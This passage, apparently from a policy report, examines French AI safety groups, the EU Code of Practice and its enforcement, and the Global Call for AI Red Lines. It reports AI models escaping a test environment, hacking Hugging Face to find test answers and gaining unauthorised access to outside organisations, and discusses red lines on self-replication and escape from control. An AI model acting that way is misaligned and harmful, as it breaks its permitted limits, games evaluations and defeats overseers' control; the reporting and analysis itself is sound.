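The first is numerical risk estimates. SaferAI has long criticised companies for never saying how likely they think a disaster is, and the Code now obliges signatories to give an estimate, if only as a range. This requirement is the closest in the Code to SaferAI's own research. It is a partial success, because a range as wide as Campos's example is much less precise than the risk tolerance SaferAI considers ideal.

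SaferAI also wanted companies to describe how harm would happen. According to Campos, most frameworks mentioned "bio threats" or cyberattacks without a single worked scenario, so outsiders could not tell whether the danger thresholds made sense. Only Meta had published such scenarios. The Code makes them a normal part of the analysis.

The first three drafts of the Code included protection for whistleblowers, but it was cut from the fourth. Campos called the cut one of the Code's biggest failures. He guessed that a large company had pushed for it but said he wasn't sure. He found the remaining passage, on safety culture, much weaker than the earlier text and hard to enforce. A separate EU law still protects whistleblowers in general, and the AI Office has since opened a reporting tool for them.

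None of this proves that SaferAI caused the two successes. Estimating risks and describing scenarios are standard practice in aviation and nuclear power, so the chairs could have taken both from there. Campos also helped write *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025), which compared the third draft's safety measures with what leading companies had already promised or done. The comparison might have been useful to the chairs, because a company can hardly call a measure impossible when a competitor has adopted it.

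The French organisations already knew several of the chairs. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired one of the Code's safety groups, had endorsed SaferAI's ratings and written papers with Segerie. Marta Ziosi, another chair, works at the Oxford institute that published both the comparison by Campos and his co-authors and, with CeSIA, a 2025 report. Markus Anderljung came from GovAI, which Segerie names as a co-host of CeSIA's event at the Paris summit. These ties made it fairly easy to get a hearing, but they also make it hard to say that the French organisations changed anyone's mind, since the chairs would probably have written a text the organisations liked anyway.

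Other campaigners were less happy with the drafts. In March 2025 several people who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology. Benifei (2025) and the other signatories argued that the Code confused the abilities that make a model powerful enough for the law to cover with the harm it does to society. They wanted protection against risks to fundamental rights and democracy as well as to health and safety, and told Virkkunen to reject the Code if it fell short. The final text lists four compulsory risks, and discrimination is not among them. The list is very close to the French safety groups' priorities, and much further from those of the French AI ethics community.

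### Who signed

The Code is voluntary, but following it gives a company a simple way to show that it is meeting its legal duties. ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies that refuse to follow the Code must convince the AI Office in another way that they comply.

Mistral agreed to sign the code within weeks of asking the Commission to suspend the same duties for two years. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic had also committed by 30 July 2025, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Mistral's two decisions are compatible because it wanted the rules delayed, and once the Commission refused, a recognised method of compliance was more useful to a small legal team than an argument with the regulator. For the safety groups, this was a bigger gain than anything they had obtained from Mistral directly. Mistral had ignored its promise in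 Seoul, but now it had to give a public authority a framework, although SaferAI would not be able to read and grade it.

Amazon and xAI signed too. Meta refused, saying that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act, but it must still meet the Act's requirements. Campos expected Meta to test the limits of the law, for example by stating on its download page that nobody may use the model in the EU. He doubted that the AI Office would accept this.

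Campos was surprised that the Code mattered so much more to companies than the Seoul promises had. Some company representatives told him it was a far higher priority. His experience was mostly with voluntary promises, and he attributed the difference to firms always having something more urgent to do than safety, even if they aren't hostile to it, until a law changes their priorities.

The French government followed the drafting through the AI Board, alongside other member states. In public it still held that the law should govern the uses of AI and not the technology, a position Chappaz repeated while the third draft was open for comment. The safety chapter instead applies to the technology itself, requiring developers to test a model before anyone has chosen a use for it. But the government did not fully pursue its position, since the delay it backed in November 2025 did not change the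 duties in the Code.

### Standards

A harmonised standard is a technical document that European standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. If a company follows it, regulators presume that the company complies with the part of the law it covers. CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* notes that the Act depends heavily on such standards. Standards from ISO, the international standards organisation, do not create this presumption in EU law by themselves, but European committees can adopt them.

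Providers of general-purpose models can rely on the Code until a harmonised standard replaces it. The Code will be available as a reference when that standard is written, so its wording could last for many years.

SaferAI helps draft European and international standards, but particular clauses are hard to credit to it because committees agree on each text jointly and publish it in their own name. The work is also slow. European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*, a joint letter to the Commission, complained that most AI standards were late and would not be ready when the high-risk duties began. The safety groups had reason to want those standards finished quickly, because the late standards became the best argument for the delay that CeSIA opposed.

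### Enforcement since August 2026

On 9 July 2026, three weeks before the AI Office could start enforcing the rules behind the Code, CeSIA and six other European organisations sent an open letter to the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. Bengio also signed, as did the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through Parliament. The signatories asked the Commission to make full use of its powers over models with systemic risk, according to CERNAI, a research centre in Pavia whose director was among them.

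Within weeks, security incidents gave the signatories a much better argument than any in the letter. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to the test. In a separate case, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations.

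On 2 August the AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order a company to reduce a risk and fine it. The two limits on a fine, 3% of worldwide turnover and €15 million, are equal for a company with a turnover of €500 million:

0.03 × €500 million = €15 million

For smaller companies the maximum fine is a fixed €15 million, so one with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined 15% of it, while the biggest American developers can never be fined more than 3%. This gives some support to the French complaint that European rules burden smaller firms most, although the Commission must also keep its fines proportionate.

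Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the first formal requests went out on 24 August. Virkkunen said the Commission wanted to know how developers stop people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor a model after release. She told Euractiv that some providers had received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). Separate letters on copyright went to more than 30 companies. Mistral did not immediately reply when Euractiv asked whether it had heard from the Commission.

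The Commission's tone hardened in September, when its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

By mid-October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the summer's hacks. Both companies had voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, *AI must remain under human direction*, 2026, citing Euronews, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

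The legal basis for enforcement is uncertain. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and lawyers told journalists that this puts the escapes out of the AI Office's reach. The exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test becomes one when the model breaks into another company's servers, though legislators were probably thinking of planned trials. The Commission may have a stronger case under the Code, which both companies signed and which covers a model's whole life, including its training. If the lawyers are right, the law is weakest during development, when dangerous abilities first appear and when safety groups most want oversight.

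It is hard to credit the July letter with any of this, because legislators had fixed the August date two years earlier and two leading laboratories had just publicly lost control of their models. The letter probably did more to show the Commission that it would have allies if it acted. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that critics were still attacking the pace and resourcing of enforcement in October. There was no sign of a fine by early December.

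### From critic to contractor

The AI Office has 36 evaluators, too few to study every severe risk on their own, so it has hired outside contractors. It split a contract for technical help with AI safety into lots, and French organisations are prominent in at least two.

| | Lot 2: cyberattacks | Lot 4: harmful manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| French members | Capgemini (leader), Wavestone, LNE | CeSIA |
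| Other members | – | Apart Research, Transluce, EquiStamp |
| Work | Model the risks, build tests, design methods for checking compliance, evaluate models on request | Model the risks in numbers and build evaluation tools |
| Made public | November 2026 | Early 2026 |

CeSIA's *Le Bon, la Brute et le Truand* announced the launch of the organisation's project, which runs until 2028. On his CV, Segerie calls himself an "official evaluator" for the Code, which makes the role sound broader than it is. The contract concerns one of the four compulsory risks, and he describes his focus as risk modelling.

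This is CeSIA's best-documented influence on European policy. A public authority chose its consortium and will use the results. If the group finds a sound way to measure whether a chatbot manipulates people, companies may eventually have to use it, because the Code requires up-to-date methods and the AI Office can revise which methods qualify. Campos thought that companies could be expected to use a good new method within eight to twelve months. In France, CeSIA had presented its ideas at the Senate twice with no visible result.

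Capgemini, a French consulting and technology group with more than 410,000 employees and a turnover of €22.5 billion in 2025, is a very different contractor. According to Capgemini (2026), the consortium will help to identify systemic risks and ensure that the Act's duties are applied. One of its partners, the LNE, also belongs to INESIA. The LNE will therefore test models for a regulator that can demand access to them, a power INESIA lacks.

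Paid evaluation already existed, usually with developers paying for tests of their own models. A developer can then stop inviting an evaluator whose findings it dislikes, which Campos thought made evaluators cautious about what they asked for and what they published. Funding from the regulator is better because it removes that pressure.

The AI Office has started to define independence for the evaluators that companies hire. Nineteen organisations discussed its proposed scoring system at a workshop in July 2026. Evaluators would need expertise in the risk they study and would have to be free of the provider's "managerial, financial or operational influence", according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

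CeSIA would do well on the financial part of such a test, since its known funders are foundations and donors. Capgemini, however, earns its money by helping businesses use AI and cloud services, which often means installing models made by the companies the AI Office supervises. A finding that led the Commission to restrict a popular model could therefore upset Capgemini's customers. That does not make its cyber tests unreliable, and few firms have as much experience of real attacks. SaferAI would face a milder version of the same problem with any company it has advised.

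The scoring system leaves out independence from the regulator, which is the more serious issue for CeSIA. The group commented on drafts of the Code, is now helping to implement part of it, and campaigns for the Commission to enforce it. What it learns in each role is useful in the others, but all three give it a reason to think well of the Code. CeSIA didn't state the value of the contract when it announced the project, but even a small share of a three-year European contract could matter a great deal to an organisation of its size.

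The money has not kept CeSIA quiet so far. Several months after the project began, it called the duties on providers "decidedly minimal" and openly asked whether the Commission would use its powers. This is only mild evidence of independence, because a campaign for more enforcement asks the AI Office to do more of the work that CeSIA is helping with. The group would risk more by reporting that the office's methods do not work or that its staff had ignored a bad result. The AI Act also requires confidentiality from everyone who helps to apply it. If the AI Office treats a company leniently over a manipulative chatbot, CeSIA may know more about the case than any other campaign group in France and be unable to discuss it.

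## The Global Call for AI Red Lines

In September 2025, CeSIA and two partners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines, CeSIA's largest international campaign. They urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no developer anywhere may cross. The campaign addresses two gaps in European rules, as the AI Act covers only models on the European market and its Code of Practice leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

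### What a red line is

*Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the campaign's website, defines red lines as prohibitions on AI uses or behaviours that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. In 2024, before the campaign began, Chinese and Western scientists meeting in Beijing agreed on a similar list of red lines. In IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, they wrote that developers should have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross them.

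In *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an article for the OECD's website, Segerie and Stuart Russell distinguished bans on uses of AI from bans on its behaviours. A ban on a use applies to people, as when a government forbids AI mass surveillance in public spaces even though the software could do it. Banning a behaviour would instead require developers to design, for example, an assistant that refuses to track the neighbours even when its owner asks. France could accept the surveillance ban under its doctrine of regulating uses rather than the technology, but it would have to change that doctrine to accept the design rule.

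The campaign's website also describes behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which is a capability. A ban on the behaviour would allow a chatbot that knows how to make a pathogen but always refuses to explain it, while a ban on the capability would not. This matters for open-weight models because anyone who downloads one can retrain it to stop refusing. A ban on capabilities would therefore restrict Mistral's business model more than that of a company that keeps its models on its own servers.

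The organisers don't endorse any particular line, but they give examples.

| Danger | Example of a ban | What negotiators would still have to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous cyberweapons | No uncontrolled release of AI agents that can disrupt critical infrastructure | Whether publishing a model's weights counts as uncontrolled release |
| Weapons of mass destruction | No deployment of systems that facilitate their development | How much help counts, compared with a good library |
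| Self-replication | No systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human authorisation | Who may authorise it |
| Escape from human control | No systems that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control | How to test this before it happens |

The self-replication example has a large loophole, because a company that uses AI to build its next model could comply just by having a manager approve the work.

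### How to check compliance

Segerie and Russell want developers to prove before release that a system will not cross the red lines. Regulators would first describe clearly acceptable and clearly unacceptable behaviour, then use case studies to narrow the grey area between them. This could work for self-replication, since a system either copies itself to another server or doesn't. It is harder for "power-seeking", because an AI that asks for more computing power may only be trying to finish its user's task.

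Segerie and Russell ask whether developers of today's language models could prove compliance with even a perfectly defined red line, and answer "probably they cannot". The models are too opaque for a proof, and testing gives only limited assurance. A tester whose 30,000 random attempts all fail to make a model cross the line can be 95% confident that fewer than one such attempt in 10,000 would succeed. But that estimate doesn't apply to attackers, who search for a method that works instead of trying things at random. In CeSIA's own 2025 tests, even the best system missed about a tenth of disguised harmful requests.

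A strict ban on any help with biological weapons would therefore probably keep every current chatbot off the market. Segerie and Russell accept this kind of consequence. They point out that regulators require a nuclear operator to show a tiny probability of failure, whether or not the operator knows how to achieve it. On its website, the campaign makes red lines sound milder, calling them the "lowest common denominator" on which states can agree. It is hard to see why governments would find it easiest to agree on a rule that no leading company could satisfy.

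To enforce the red lines, the organisers propose a treaty, national regulators that license and audit advanced systems, and an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. A separate treaty proposal from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, describes inspections in more detail. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a developer planning a large training run would report its code, data and expected computation. Inspectors would examine the data inside the company's secure building, American and Chinese officials on site would have to approve the run, and the treaty body could ask for data from the model at set points during training.

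This would verify how much computing a developer uses, which is fairly easy to inspect because large training runs need enormous data centres. It wouldn't show whether the finished model refuses to help a terrorist. In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a researcher from the institute conceded that verification has trouble distinguishing benign AI work from dangerous work. The legal scholars Martin and Kelly are more optimistic. They argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) that governments can set limits that outsiders can audit on how companies develop and release advanced AI. They are probably right about a few very large training runs, but nobody has a comparable method for models that thousands of people have already downloaded.

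### The launch and the French signatures

Segerie recalls that some of his colleagues thought they could finish the project within ten days of the Paris summit, but it took seven months. On 22 September 2025 Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace laureate, announced the Call at the high-level meeting for the UN's 80th anniversary. CeSIA organised the Call with The Future Society and the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Russell founded at Berkeley. Another 20 organisations were partners, according to Global Call for AI Red Lines' *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025).

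More than 200 prominent people and 70 organisations had signed by the launch, and the totals later passed 300 and 90. The signatories include Bengio, his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and the economist Joseph Stiglitz. OpenAI's chief scientist and Anthropic's head of information security signed as individuals, but their employers did not. The well-known Chinese developer Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, did sign. SaferAI had listed it among the companies that broke their Seoul promise to publish a safety framework, so signing the Call evidently requires very little of a company.

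The list is impressive, but Segerie overstates it in his CV, crediting it with "10 former heads of state". The press release counted nine former heads of state *or ministers*, and the website names only three former presidents and one former prime minister.

The French signatories come mostly from science and civil society. They include the climate scientist Jean Jouzel, the former environment minister Brice Lalonde, and Joseph Sifakis, a Grenoble computer scientist who won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Thibaut Bruttin, the head of Reporters Without Borders, also signed, as did Laurence Devillers, a Sorbonne professor known for her work on AI ethics. Their support helps CeSIA answer the charge that the safety movement ignores present harms. Nicolas Miailhe's endorsement is weaker because he founded The Future Society, one of the organisers. The website lists no serving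 French minister and nobody from Mistral. SaferAI is also missing, though ML4Good and the international PauseAI movement are listed.

The French government appears never to have answered the Call directly. It came closest at the UN Security Council later that week, when France's representative agreed with Secretary-General António Guterres that no autonomous weapon should make life-or-death decisions without human control. That position commits France to banning one use of AI, in an area where the state already controls its own armed forces, and does not address what Mistral may build.

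### From the Security Council to New Delhi

Bengio told the same UN Security Council meeting about the Call, a campaign run partly by a small French group. Segerie wrote that almost all the Council's members favoured AI regulation or red lines. His evidence doesn't fully support this, since the Chinese and French remarks he quotes both concern autonomous weapons. Another red line proposed at the meeting was that AI should never make prohibited weapons easier to acquire. Segerie said the campaign hadn't asked for it and that he considered some red lines "pretty useless".

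The organisers then held six workshops in five countries in six months. They report that the same six dangers "surfaced independently" each time: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and harm to children. "Independently" overstates the case, because the same organisers convened the workshops and had already published examples.

The most important workshop, "Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks", took place in New Delhi in February 2026, alongside the fourth AI summit. CeSIA co-hosted it, and officials from five governments, the EU and UNESCO attended. The campaign had hoped that states would endorse some initial red lines at the summit. Instead, they signed a declaration whose seven sections each describe voluntary initiatives without legal force. CeSIA counted 15 uses of "voluntary" in the declaration, more than any other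 word except "AI".

CeSIA contrasted this with statements by three company heads around the same time. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said a global treaty with verification, signed by China, was possible, and Sam Altman of OpenAI said the world might need something like the IAEA. CeSIA concluded that industry leaders agreed on the need for a binding framework, but the third, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, had asked only for dialogue and, ideally, minimum shared standards. Chief executives also risk little by supporting a treaty that the American government has already rejected.

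In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute published a model treaty on advanced AI, written with more than 25 specialists in international governance. CeSIA worked on its red lines, which cover autonomous cyberweapons, help with weapons of mass destruction, and getting around human control. Readers can choose between clauses and download their own version. The treaty fills part of the gap that the Call left, because it gives diplomats a draft they can amend. There is no sign that any government has adopted the text as a basis for talks.

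### What 1,534 submissions can show

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and invited written contributions beforehand. CeSIA analysed all 1,534 of them, a total consistent with the count of more than 1,500 in IT-Online. It found that 73% cited safety, that nine in ten proposed at least one governance measure, and that binding instruments were more popular than voluntary ones, even among companies. CeSIA put every submission in an online explorer with the quotations behind its figures, so readers can check individual cases. It said little in its announcement about how it sorted the answers.

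The UN's form probably pushed the safety figure up. It listed seven themes, with "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" at the top, and let respondents choose up to four, as the submission from the technology trade association CCIA (2026) shows. If everyone had picked four themes at random, 57% would have chosen safety. This comparison applies only if CeSIA counted choices on the form rather than mentions in the text. In that case, 73% would still show a real preference for safety, but a smaller one than it seems.

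"Safety" is also a broad label. CCG and GNI (2026), a Delhi research centre and a digital-rights network, chose the safety theme but wanted the UN to look beyond the risks of the most advanced models. Their answer counts as concern about safety even though it does not support CeSIA's priorities.

The 1,534 respondents chose to take part, and people who write to the UN about AI governance probably favour it. The results therefore can't be assumed accurate to about two percentage points, as they could with a random sample of that size. The submissions were less geographically skewed than one might expect. More than half came from Asia and Africa, according to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, and those continents have over three-quarters of the world's people. But civil society groups sent the largest share, and counting submissions gives a five-person charity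 the same weight as a government.

The Dialogue's co-chairs reported different priorities. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the recurring themes as global divides in AI, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and international cooperation. CeSIA's figures are good evidence that many organisations engaged with the UN would welcome binding rules, but not that governments plan to negotiate them.

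### The objections

Some of the toughest criticism came from people who share CeSIA's fears. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, objected there that the Call didn't answer the central question of what the lines were. Segerie replied that including a specific line would probably have been "suicidal for the whole project". Even the core team disagreed on wording, and he thought some versions would have done harm. The organisers also left out the word "extinction" because it would have put off most of the heads of state and organisations. They wrote about losing "meaningful human control" instead.

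This was a sensible way to build a coalition, but it makes the signatures weaker evidence of agreement. Stiglitz and Hinton both want international limits, but the Call doesn't show whether they want the same ones.

Another critic saw no natural place to draw a line, because AI improves gradually. Segerie answers that other industries use arbitrary thresholds without much trouble. A regulator might tolerate a one in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year for a nuclear plant, and Segerie wouldn't mind if the figure were ten times higher or lower. He also pointed to a threshold OpenAI had set itself, which is precise enough for an auditor to check. The company says that if AI made a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months running, it would halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. In March 2026 CeSIA co-organised a London workshop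 where Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other laboratories compared their thresholds. This may be the quickest way to get usable definitions, but it would also let the companies write the first draft of their own limits.

The lack of American consent is a more serious obstacle. Michael Kratsios, speaking for the Trump administration in New Delhi, "totally" rejected global governance of AI. The campaign replies that countries have made treaties without the great powers before, such as the 1997 ban on landmines. But a country that gives up its own mines makes its own fields safer even if the United States keeps its mines, whereas a French promise not to build an AI that escapes human control protects nobody in France if a Californian company builds one. A treaty among other countries could still work by keeping non-compliant models out of their markets, and the EU already has the legal power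 to withdraw a model. That would mean a fight with the United States, and the French government has shown little wish to start one.

The organisers also cite the Biological Weapons Convention of 1975 as proof that rivals can agree. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran a huge secret weapons programme, which a treaty without inspectors could not stop. Governments find enforcement and verification the hardest parts of the Call to accept, but Segerie says it asks for them because of this sort of history.

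The Call may be mainly symbolic. Segerie came close to conceding this when he said that 300 media mentions of Nobel laureates wanting global AI rules were "already pretty good, even if the policy never gets realized". Publicity has some value, since officials rarely work on a subject nobody has raised with them. But the organisers sometimes claim to have achieved more than publicity. In a passage about progress since the launch, their website lists JD Vance and Pope Francis among leaders who voiced support for binding international guardrails. Francis died five months before the launch, and Vance had used his speech in Paris to attack regulation.

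### The end of 2026

The organisers had published a timetable, so it is easy to see how far governments have got.

| What the campaign hoped for | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2026: states endorse initial red lines in New Delhi | A declaration of voluntary initiatives |
| July 2026: the UN Dialogue's outcome document sets out clear red lines | A co-chairs' summary of themes and areas of agreement |
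| By December 2026: a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or a group of ministers launching them | A joint statement by 21 countries and the European Commission that launches no negotiations |

The September joint statement is the closest governments have come to the Call. The leaders of Germany, Canada, Spain, Singapore and others asked for mandatory tests before release and outside assessment. They also wanted UN members to consider a new body that would verify compliance and convene states when AI crosses agreed thresholds (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). Officials from Canada, Singapore and the EU had attended CeSIA's workshop seven months earlier, which may have influenced the statement. But the summer's incidents probably did more to persuade the leaders, since the statement refers to AI systems that had escaped safety tests and broken into real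 computers.

France did not sign, nor did the United States, China, Britain, Japan or India. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted France's absence in its headline. Macron pressed for stronger controls at the UN that same week, while Trump rejected any international scheme, according to Aguirre's *Statement* (2026). Seven weeks later, Macron published his own appeal in Paris. A week after the UN meetings, American technology executives signed a "morally binding" accord to police themselves, according to Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026). China had meanwhile founded its own World AI Cooperation Organization with 28 other countries. Each of the two leading AI powers is thus building an arrangement that the other does not control, which makes a single set of red lines less likely.

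Even the proposed ban on autonomous weapons, which has the longest diplomatic history, has stalled. Talks under a UN convention ended in November with an agreement to keep talking, although most countries wanted to start negotiating a treaty, according to Future of Life Institute's *Negotiations on Slaughterbots conclude with frustration* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so a few states can block the rest. France had told the Security Council a year earlier that it fully agreed with the principle.

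Guterres has asked countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, Euronews reported on 24 November (*UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). This in effect moves the campaign's deadline to late 2027. The next UN Dialogue is due to meet in New York on 3 and 4 May.

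## The French government's return to AI safety in 2026

France did not sign the September statement, but its ministers had been promoting "safe AI" since the spring, starting in the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies that France chaired in 2026. *Présidence française du G7 Filière numérique* (2026), the French G7 Presidency's press kit for a meeting of digital ministers on 29 May, says that governments had agreed on AI safety in 2023 and 2024 but had since turned more towards innovation. This fairly describes Macron's own summit in February 2025, which the press kit praises for reaching a "broad consensus".

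### What France asked of the G7

The presidency's main aim was to reduce global economic imbalances. Safe AI was the first of four priorities in its digital programme, ahead of AI adoption, the sector's resilience and the protection of children online. Officials had held four rounds of talks since February, and each priority had a 70-minute session on the day.

France wanted its partners to recognise that people could misuse AI for cyberattacks, disinformation, and chemical, biological, radiological or explosive weapons, and to treat AI safety as a "global common good". It also wanted more developers to report publicly on how they manage risks under the Hiroshima process, a voluntary G7 scheme that Japan started in 2023. The press kit mentions loss of control only as a risk that governments had discussed at Bletchley Park, and France did not ask its partners to recognise it. In May, "safe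 AI" therefore mostly meant AI that criminals and hostile states could not misuse.

Industrial policy still shaped the programme. Officials wrote that the AI Act should now have influence beyond Europe, so that nobody would gain an advantage from laxer rules. In 2023 the same worry about competitors had led the French government to argue for weaker European rules. Strict rules for everyone would address that worry just as well, and by 2026 Mistral had to comply with the European rules anyway. In its chapter on adoption, the French G7 Presidency also promoted open-source AI and described the security risks of open-source AI as "supposed".

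The G7 ministers accepted part of this. In their declaration, they recognised that AI systems can have design flaws and security weaknesses, and that people may misuse them for cyberattacks and to develop chemical, biological and radiological capabilities. They also promised that, while France still chaired the G7, they would start discussing how to make AI risk assessments easier to compare. The discussions would include the OECD and members of the international network of AI safety institutes, which had by then dropped "safety" from its name.

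The G7 ministers dropped other French requests. They did not mention disinformation, only AI-generated content that people use "to deceive and defraud", and they left out the "common good". The French heading *Promouvoir une IA sûre* became "Promoting Secure AI", and the ministers used the word "safe" only about children. This was not just a translator's choice, because the press kit uses the same French adjective for the "safe" AI of the 2024 Seoul Declaration. A G7 declaration needs every member's consent, and the American delegate was Michael Kratsios, who had rejected global governance of AI in New Delhi three months earlier. American resistance is the most likely reason for the change, but there is no direct evidence for it.

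Reporters paid more attention to other subjects. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) found progress on protecting children but only a brief mention of AI's energy use. The declaration's energy passage still contains two stray closing brackets, apparently left over from the talks, since negotiators bracket disputed wording.

### Mythos and the June shutdown

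By the time the ministers met, Claude Mythos Preview had made the cyber risk much easier to explain to a government. Anthropic tested the model in spring 2026 and reported that it had found, on its own, thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used operating systems and web browsers. The company judged it too dangerous for public release and gave access to about 20 companies. Several governments reacted with alarm, according to the May 2026 issue of CeSIA's newsletter, *Téléphone rouge*.

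CeSIA welcomed the restricted release of Mythos but warned that competitors would soon publish models with similar skills. About two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, which experts judged to be as capable as Mythos. This confirmed CeSIA's warning and showed the limits of what a careful company can do alone. CeSIA also concluded that a few companies were both creating the threat and selling the only adequate defence against it, because the best way to find flaws in a computer system is to attack it with tools as good as the attackers'. French officials could easily share that conclusion.

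That dependence became a practical problem on 12 June, when the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Macron was due to host the G7 leaders at Évian three days later. Anthropic shut the models down worldwide without notice (Bitter, 2026, *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*). According to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026), the United States had blocked foreign nationals from using the technology.

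French officials had argued since 2023 that a country relying on American AI could lose access to it at any time. The US government had now given them an example, and had cited safety as its reason. A French government that ignored the safety debate would therefore have no say in decisions that could cut off tools French companies used.

### Évian: safety and access

The leaders discussed AI on 17 June, the last day of the summit, over a working lunch about "ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment" of the technology. The heads of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, joined a G7 leaders' session for the first time. France had also invited the head of a leading AI company from every other G7 member and one from India. Bitter reads this guest list as a sign that none of the other members wanted to depend on the United States.

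Macron told reporters it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger of the most advanced models, but called their reaction "strictly nationalist", according to the American radio station WOKV. He wanted the countries' security agencies to cooperate first, so that governments could deal with each other directly. At the lunch, Sam Altman of OpenAI made a more ambitious proposal for an international forum that would set globally accepted testing standards and impartially analyse models' capabilities and dangers (Newsday, 2026).

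The Europeans cared at least as much about access to the best models as about safety. Ursula von der Leyen argued that letting Europeans use these models safely was in the "mutual interest", according to The National (2026). The leaders discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would let selected countries use advanced American models. Macron had already talked through options with Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

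The agreed text on AI was fairly narrow. In response to the "rapid advancement" of frontier models, the G7 leaders asked their finance ministers and central bank governors to assess how such models could affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026). A group of cybersecurity experts would also share information. The leaders also agreed on "impartial evaluations" and common standards for assessing AI models. This commitment was the most useful to the safety groups, but it did not name a body to carry out the evaluations or set a start date.

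France made concessions to get even this. According to Chatham House's *Macron's Evian summit shows the limits Trump places on the G7* (2026), Macron moved the summit so that it would not clash with Donald Trump's birthday celebrations, and kept whole subjects off the agenda. The summit did not settle how other countries should deal with American and Chinese AI used on their territory. The concessions were reasonable for a host who needed Trump to attend, but such a meeting was never likely to produce binding limits on American companies.

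### From July to the Security Council

The July incidents changed the kind of danger under discussion. Mythos had raised concerns about what attackers might do with a powerful model, but no outside attacker was involved when two unreleased OpenAI models left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. CeSIA had warned for years about systems that act outside their developers' control, and French officials now had a real case to discuss.

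The French government did not use its first opportunity to respond with other governments. On 21 September the office of Alexander Stubb, the Finnish president, published the call for control of frontier AI, whose signatories insisted that AI remain under human direction, supervision and control. Its backers included Germany, Spain, the Netherlands, Ireland, Denmark, Canada, Australia and South Africa. Two days later, Le Monde Informatique wrote that France had not joined "for now", that the AI minister, Anne Le Hénanff, had not reacted, and that not signing did not amount to opposition.

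The French government appears to have given no reason. It may have disliked the demand for mandatory tests before release, which goes beyond what it had supported in Europe. It may also have wanted to keep the larger powers in the discussions, since none of them had signed either, or to save its signature for a text of its own. The last explanation looks more likely given what Macron later did in November.

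On 23 September, the UN Security Council debated AI, as it had a year earlier. Macron argued at the UN that week for stronger controls, and at the end of October his foreign minister was still discussing what Le Grand Continent, in Puel's *Les Nations unies face aux puissances de l'intelligence artificielle* (2026), called an unprecedented episode at the Council. Within three days, France had declined to join a written call for control of AI and asked for more control in a speech. The two are compatible if Paris wanted to reach the same goal by another route, but a speech commits a government to less than joining a written call does.

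### The defence council and the fridges

According to the headline of Loupia's article, the defence council of 14 October put AI in the same category as nuclear weapons and space. The council meets in secret, so there is no public record of what it decided about AI. In 2025 Macron had discussed AI mainly with investors and innovators, but now he was discussing it with the ministers and officials who deal with attacks on the country.

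France accused Iran of a cyberattack that month on the refrigeration networks of about 700 shops, including Intermarché and E.Leclerc supermarkets. The hackers made cooling units defrost, spoiling food and setting some of the equipment on fire. Jean-Noël Barrot, the foreign minister, called it the first large-scale cyber sabotage on French soil, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The reported accusation did not involve AI, but the attack probably made it easier to persuade the government that models able to find thousands of security flaws are a national problem.

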